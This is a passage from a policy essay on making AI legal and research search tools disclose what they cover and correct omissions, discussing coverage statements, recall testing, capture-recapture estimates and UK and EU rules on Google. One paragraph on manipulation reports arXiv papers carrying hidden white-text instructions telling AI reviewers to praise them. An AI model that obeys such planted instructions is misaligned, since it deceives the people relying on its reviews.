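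### Who gains from open collections?

Critics of open data suspect it mainly helps the largest AI companies, which have the most computing power to use it. The funders of Harvard's collection do not dispel that suspicion. Transparent Books tries to avoid the problem by limiting itself to noncommercial use.

The limit may hurt small companies more than large ones. Litigation over Anthropic's training data revealed that the company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which a start-up like Ross couldn't have done. The known users of Harvard's collection are mostly small or academic projects, including two language models trained only on English text, one from before 1913 and the other from before 1931. Large companies seldom disclose their training data, so they may be using the collection too. The British archive's list of licence holders includes LexisNexis, a PhD student, individual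 barristers and many start-ups, but no large AI developer.

Exclusive access seems a bigger danger than open access. OpenAI gave $50 million to a group of research institutions, including Oxford's Bodleian Library, which is digitising rare texts. When OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, the library said anything it digitised would be for everyone, its digital chief told the Associated Press. OpenAI can still benefit on those terms, but it can't keep the material from a competitor the way Thomson Reuters did with Ross.

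## What could AI providers be required to disclose and correct?

Even if the courts signed, logged and numbered every decision, the tenant's AI system might still leave out the one from 1974. Few laws require the operator to tell her what the system searched or to correct its answer.

Whether outsiders can contest an AI retrieval system depends on whether they can learn what it covers, detect that an answer left something out, get somebody to review the omission, and go elsewhere if that fails. Each of these depends on the others. A tenant can't complain that an answer left out a legal decision she has never heard of, and a second product won't help her if it searches the same index as the first.

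### A coverage statement for a legal search tool

An operator could publish a coverage statement, a short page that lists the system's sources and their dates, the gaps the operator knows about, anything it has removed and why, and changes to the standing instructions that shape the answers. (A dated list of such changes would have shown whether somebody altered America.gov's instructions in its first two days.)

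Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, describe a search system in enough detail for anyone to write its disclosure statement. They built it to test how well AI models write opinions on German public law, which governs dealings between people and the state. The system is an experiment, but a product's statement could look much the same.

| Material | What the system can search |
|---|---|
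| Federal statutes | 106,354 provisions, as of 9 February 2026 |
| State statutes | Bavaria only: 7,008 provisions, as of 31 August 2026 |
| EU law | Almost none |
| Court decisions | No full texts; 38,966 headnotes from Bavarian public-law courts, 2015–2020 |
| Earlier versions of statutes | None |

The German tenant who emailed an objection in February 2025 could use this system, because section 574b is federal law and the copy is newer than the amendment. The driver whose blood the police took in March 2017 could not, because the system has only the current code. A homeowner in Hamburg who wants to add a storey needs Hamburg's building code, which is state law and isn't in the system. The system might answer all three with equal confidence, but they could check the table in less than a minute to see whether it has the law they need.

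Zubaer and colleagues gave the AI models a similar warning. Their instructions said that the retrieved provisions were an incomplete selection and that missing provisions, including state law, could still apply to the case. People who read AI answers should get the same warning.

A coverage statement would not help users find a decision that is in the index but ranked 130th. It also works better for a defined collection than for the open web. The operator of a general chatbot can't list every page the chatbot might find, but it could disclose which search engine the chatbot uses, whether the chatbot reads whole papers or only abstracts, and which large publishers block it.

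### What operators already have to disclose

Most existing duties concern training data or ranking. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Readers can't learn from either summary which collection a system searches when it answers. The AI Act also classes tools that help judges research the law as high-risk, but that class does not include the tenant's chatbot. High-risk tools face stricter duties, though the EU has moved to delay these duties.

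Search engines have more specific duties. Since 2020 an EU regulation has required them to publish the main factors that determine their rankings, although the European Commission has proposed repealing it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further after designating Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on Google alone.

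The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains a fair ranking rule that takes effect on 17 December 2026. The rule covers ordinary search results and those in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers. Google must explain publicly how it ranks results and announce important changes in advance. Website owners get at least 30 business days' notice if they can do something about a change, and 15 if the change may shift rankings a lot but calls for no particular action. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, cites Google's addition of the language model BERT to its search engine in 2019 as a change that would probably have needed the shorter notice.

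A separate British rule, imposed on 3 June 2026, lets publishers withhold their content from Google's AI features. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers can do this without losing their place in ordinary results, and that Google plans to offer the same controls worldwide. The rule gives publishers useful bargaining power, but if a medical journal opts out, AI Overviews can no longer draw on its papers. Google must explain how it uses publishers' content, but the CMA's summary of the rule mentions no requirement to tell readers that a relevant source has opted out.

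### Testing a system from outside

An operator's coverage statement may be wrong or out of date, so somebody also has to test the system. The simplest way is to ask it questions that the tester can already answer. For tenancy law, a tester could pick 500 binding decisions, write a separate question that each one answers, and count how often the system cites the right decision. The tester should pick the decisions from the courts' own lists, because a sample from search results would include only decisions that some search can already find.

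Running each question several times, in different words, helps to distinguish chance misses from real gaps. If a system has a 40% chance of finding a decision on each try, and the tries are independent, it will miss the decision ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). A decision that never appears in ten runs is therefore probably missing from the corpus or ranked very low.

Kudelka's audit of literature search tools used a procedure that others could copy. It fixed the wording of the prompt, kept at most 20 records from each run, and checked whether each record's DOI, a permanent identifier for a paper, led to the right paper. It also repeated the searches, for 16 runs in all, to see how much the results varied.

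Results also need breaking down by group, because an average can hide a total failure. Suppose a system finds 80% of the relevant records for 98% of questions and none for the other 2%, which all come from one small state. Its average recall is

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 0% = 78.4%

Tenants in that state never get a relevant record, yet a tester could easily dismiss the 1.6-point drop as chance. A random sample of 100 questions would contain only about two of theirs. A tester should choose a fixed number of questions for each state, decade, language and level of court, perhaps using retrievability scores to decide which groups to examine first. Fifty questions per group are enough to expose a total failure but not to rule out a small one. A system that finds the right record all 50 times could still have a true failure rate of about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

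Outsiders can run these tests without the operator's help, but they can't see the logs. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for breaching a related duty by obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the strictest parts of the act apply only to services the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Specialist tools for lawyers or scientists are far too small to qualify.

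### A missing body of law that barely moved the average

The German benchmark shows how an overall score can hide a serious gap. It consists of 81 practice exam cases from a University of Passau course, with model solutions that cite an average of about 52 provisions each. About 39% of the citations are to state law. Zubaer and colleagues counted how many of the cited provisions their search returned, first with federal statutes alone and then with Bavarian statutes added.

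| Measure | Federal statutes only | Federal and Bavarian statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cited provisions present in the corpus | 54.2% | 91.3% |
| Recall in the top ten passages | 2.28% | 3.50% |
| Recall for state law alone | 0% | 4.31% |

Somebody who saw only the middle row might conclude that the two systems were about equally bad. The federal-only system's recall was a third lower, but that is a difference of just over one percentage point. Zubaer and colleagues call overall recall "the wrong number to report here", which seems right, because a user with a question about state law would have got nothing relevant from the federal-only system.

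Recall was low partly because ten passages can cover at most about 19% of 52 provisions. The search was also poor enough to hide most of the difference between the two collections. A perfect search with no limit on passages would have found 54% of the cited provisions in one collection and 91% in the other, so gaps in a corpus will matter more as search improves.

Grading the finished opinions would not have exposed the gap either. Adding the Bavarian statutes changed five AI models' scores by −0.8 to +1.8 points out of 100. The search returned little of the added law, and the models may have known some of it already. Across 32 models, those better at reciting statutes from memory tended to write better opinions (rank correlation 0.92). When Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models nearly every provision the solutions cited, scores rose by only 2 to 6 points.

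The opinions also left out many provisions without saying so. Without search, the 32 models cited an average of 14.5 provisions per case. About 56% of the cited provisions were in the model solution, but the models cited only 16% of the solution's provisions.

The benchmark has limits, since its cases come from a single course and three AI models graded the opinions. Zubaer and colleagues also keep the cases private so that AI companies can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking the model solutions. A regulator that ran such tests would have the same problem, but it could publish each year's questions after writing new ones.

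### Estimating what every search missed

When nobody knows the correct answers to test against, a method from ecology called capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how much is missing. To count fish, ecologists mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two searches on the same question find 40 and 30 relevant records, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first one's 40. If it also found half of all the relevant records, then its 30 are half of the total, which must be 60:

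N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records each search found, and m is the number both found. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different records, so both probably missed about 10.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but searches by AI tools that share sources are not. If the tools' common index lacks another 40 relevant records, neither search can find them, and the estimate will still be 60 although the true total is 100.

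The estimate can be badly wrong even with a complete index, because most searches favour the same prominent records. Suppose there are 100 relevant decisions, 40 well known and 60 obscure, and each of two searches has an 80% chance of finding any well-known decision and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each search finds 38 decisions, with about 26 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 55. Together the searches find about 50, so the estimate implies that they missed about five, when they actually missed about 50.

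The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when it comes from two similar tools. Comparing an AI tool with a librarian who works from printed digests would be more informative, but two searches designed to look in different places will overlap too little, which can make the estimate too high. Somebody also has to remove irrelevant results first. Two searches seldom return the same ones, so leaving them in inflates the total.

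### Getting an omission reviewed

Search engines already run a large appeals system. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who objected that searches for his name brought up 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of his property to pay debts. The newspaper could leave the notices online, but since then people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to stop listing a page in searches for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public interest in it outweighs their privacy.

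An applicant fills in a web form, the search company decides, and the applicant can challenge a refusal before a data protection authority or a court. Google has ruled on millions of pages and removed roughly half of them from its search results. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice added that people who can prove a page is manifestly inaccurate don't need to win a case against its publisher before the search company has to remove it from results.

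Delisting shows that a search company can handle individual appeals on a huge scale, but it removes records from results, while the tenant needs a way to get a record included. Google has a good reason not to tell readers which records it removed, since a specific notice would reveal that the person had something to hide. Instead, it puts a general notice about possible removals under most searches for a name, whether or not it has removed anything.

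The British fair ranking rule comes closer to this. The CMA defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, so a court, a library or a blogger qualifies. If Google's staff penalise a site by hand, for instance for spam, its owner can ask Google to reconsider. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* set a target of 14 business days for a proper reply. If Google has manually excluded a site from its index, the owner can also use a separate dispute procedure.

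Website owners can also report that a ranking change is harming a British market, but not merely that a rival now ranks above them. If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days, Google must report the matter to the CMA. Each brand counts separately even if one company owns them all, so a newspaper group with 50 titles could reach the threshold alone, but the few sites that publish housing tribunal decisions could not. The CMA can still take up a matter on its own initiative.

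An earlier draft would have required Google to investigate serious complaints itself and publish a report. Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. That seems sensible, since a company is a poor judge of the damage it causes. But the complaints procedure is for publishers, and it gives readers no right to complain that an answer left something out.

A better procedure for AI answers would start with a reader's complaint. If a law librarian later tells the tenant about the 1974 decision, the tenant could send the reference to the operator, which would have to find out at what stage its system missed the decision. The operator could then add the decision if it is not in the corpus, or repair the text if the scan is unreadable. The same procedure would work for a missing warning that a later court had overruled a case. Because these complaints have clear answers,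 an operator could reasonably be required to reply in writing within a couple of weeks.

A decision that the search ranked too low is harder to correct. Moving it up pushes something else down, and a system with thousands of manual exceptions would soon be unmanageable. The British rule also excludes complaints about one site's rank relative to another's. But ranking and writing may well cause more omissions than gaps in the corpus do, so operators should at least count such complaints and look for patterns. They might find, for example, that most of the missed decisions date from before 1980.

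### Going elsewhere

If the operator ignores the tenant, she can switch to another product, and competition law aims to make switching easier. In September 2026 the CMA (2026) proposed requiring Google to ask people to choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and again every year. The list would include AI assistants that meet certain criteria, and every service on it would have to credit its sources clearly. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the regulator was still analysing responses on 5 November and expects to decide by the end of the year.

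The EU is also trying to help competitors build better products. In July 2026 it ordered Google, under its Digital Markets Act, to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), both AI chatbots and search engines qualify for the data. They get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, with each user's location given only by region.

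Search records show which results people found useful for which questions, much as the headnotes showed Ross which passages answered a legal question. Unlike Thomson Reuters, Google can no longer refuse to share its knowledge. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of the unique queries, presumably starting with the rare ones, so a competitor would never have seen a tenant's oddly worded question about a cashed cheque. The data doesn't include the index itself, so a new search engine still has to collect the pages.

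A week later the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, The Next Web). The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search favours services from its own corporate group, such as those for shopping, flights and hotels. That part of the fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the group's turnover, and the finding doesn't cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The ban on self-preference would not help a court whose judgments rank badly for some other reason.

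Switching also achieves little if several assistants on a choice screen depend on the same company's web index. Regulators could reveal this cheaply by requiring each service to name the index it uses.

### Giving experts a say in the content

In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) want to change who decides what an AI system treats as correct. They write about education, where students often ask AI whether they have understood something. If a teacher gets this wrong, the student can ask another teacher or check a textbook, and the school can hold the teacher responsible. They argue that AI systems now do the same expert work, but the rules treat them only as tools.

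One proposed solution is an "open cognitive graph", a public map of a subject's concepts that shows which to learn first and which mistakes are common. AI suggests entries, and experts accept, change or reject them. Each entry lists the experts behind it, the evidence for it and the date it was last checked. The graph has a "trunk" for what the field agrees on and "branches" for different views.

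A similar structure could work for law. The trunk would contain facts that official acts settle, such as the dates of each version of section 574b or the 1998 overruling of a 1974 decision, and the branches would contain competing interpretations. This resembles the database of official acts that De Martim proposed, with a public procedure for correcting it.

Li and colleagues argue convincingly that companies have no good procedures for settling disputed claims about knowledge. Their suggestion that people can only wait for a company to retrain its model goes too far, at least for retrieval systems, where an operator can replace a faulty document the same day. Their plan would also need a lot of expert labour, as the Free Law Project's citator benchmark did. A map helps only if the model's answers follow it.

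### Free speech, secrets and manipulation

The strongest legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects a publisher's choice of what to print. In a 2014 case, writers and video producers who support democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu, alleging that it kept their work out of its American results at the Chinese government's behest. A federal judge in New York ruled that Baidu's selection was protected speech and dismissed the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court took a similar view of how social media companies choose and arrange other people's posts, though it left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

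An American law that forced an AI system to include particular records would therefore be hard to defend in court. A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend, because courts let governments require businesses to publish plain facts about their services. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A duty to explain why an answer left out a particular decision would be easier to challenge than a duty to list sources and their dates, which are close to plain facts.

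Operators may also object that their sources are trade secrets, since a competitor could copy a good list and some licences are confidential. But an operator can disclose that it lacks a publisher's journals without revealing the price the publisher asked. The British rule offers a workable compromise for more sensitive information. Google may withhold information about a ranking change from the public if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it withheld and why.

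Manipulation is a more serious worry, because people who know exactly how a system ranks documents can write documents to suit it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to praise them. The CMA accepted Google's argument about manipulation, so Google need not publish details that could lead to it. The CMA also doesn't expect Google to reveal the indirect signals behind its scores.

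This argument is much stronger for ranking formulas than for coverage statements. Knowing that a system has Bavarian statutes up to 31 August 2026 doesn't help anyone insert a false one. The risk also depends on the type of record, because only a court can add a decision to its own list, while many people can post a preprint and almost anyone can post a web page.

### When a government demands a correction

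A right to demand corrections could also become a tool of political pressure. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Such a ranking is largely an opinion, but Bailey presented his demand as a matter of consumer protection and accurate facts. A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit might change the answer without its users knowing.

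A law could reduce this risk by giving a court or an independent regulator, rather than an elected official, the power to order corrections. It could also require operators to publish every request from a government, and it could favour additions, such as retraction notices and dated labels, over removals.

The best protection may be to require every demand for a correction to cite a record. Someone who complains that an answer ignores a repeal can cite the repealing act, and anyone can check it. Bailey had no official ranking of presidents to cite. This safeguard is weakest where the government can alter the record. If an agency takes down a dataset, it can truthfully say that its website does not contain the figures an AI system quotes, and the operator will need someone else's copy to show that the figures were ever there.
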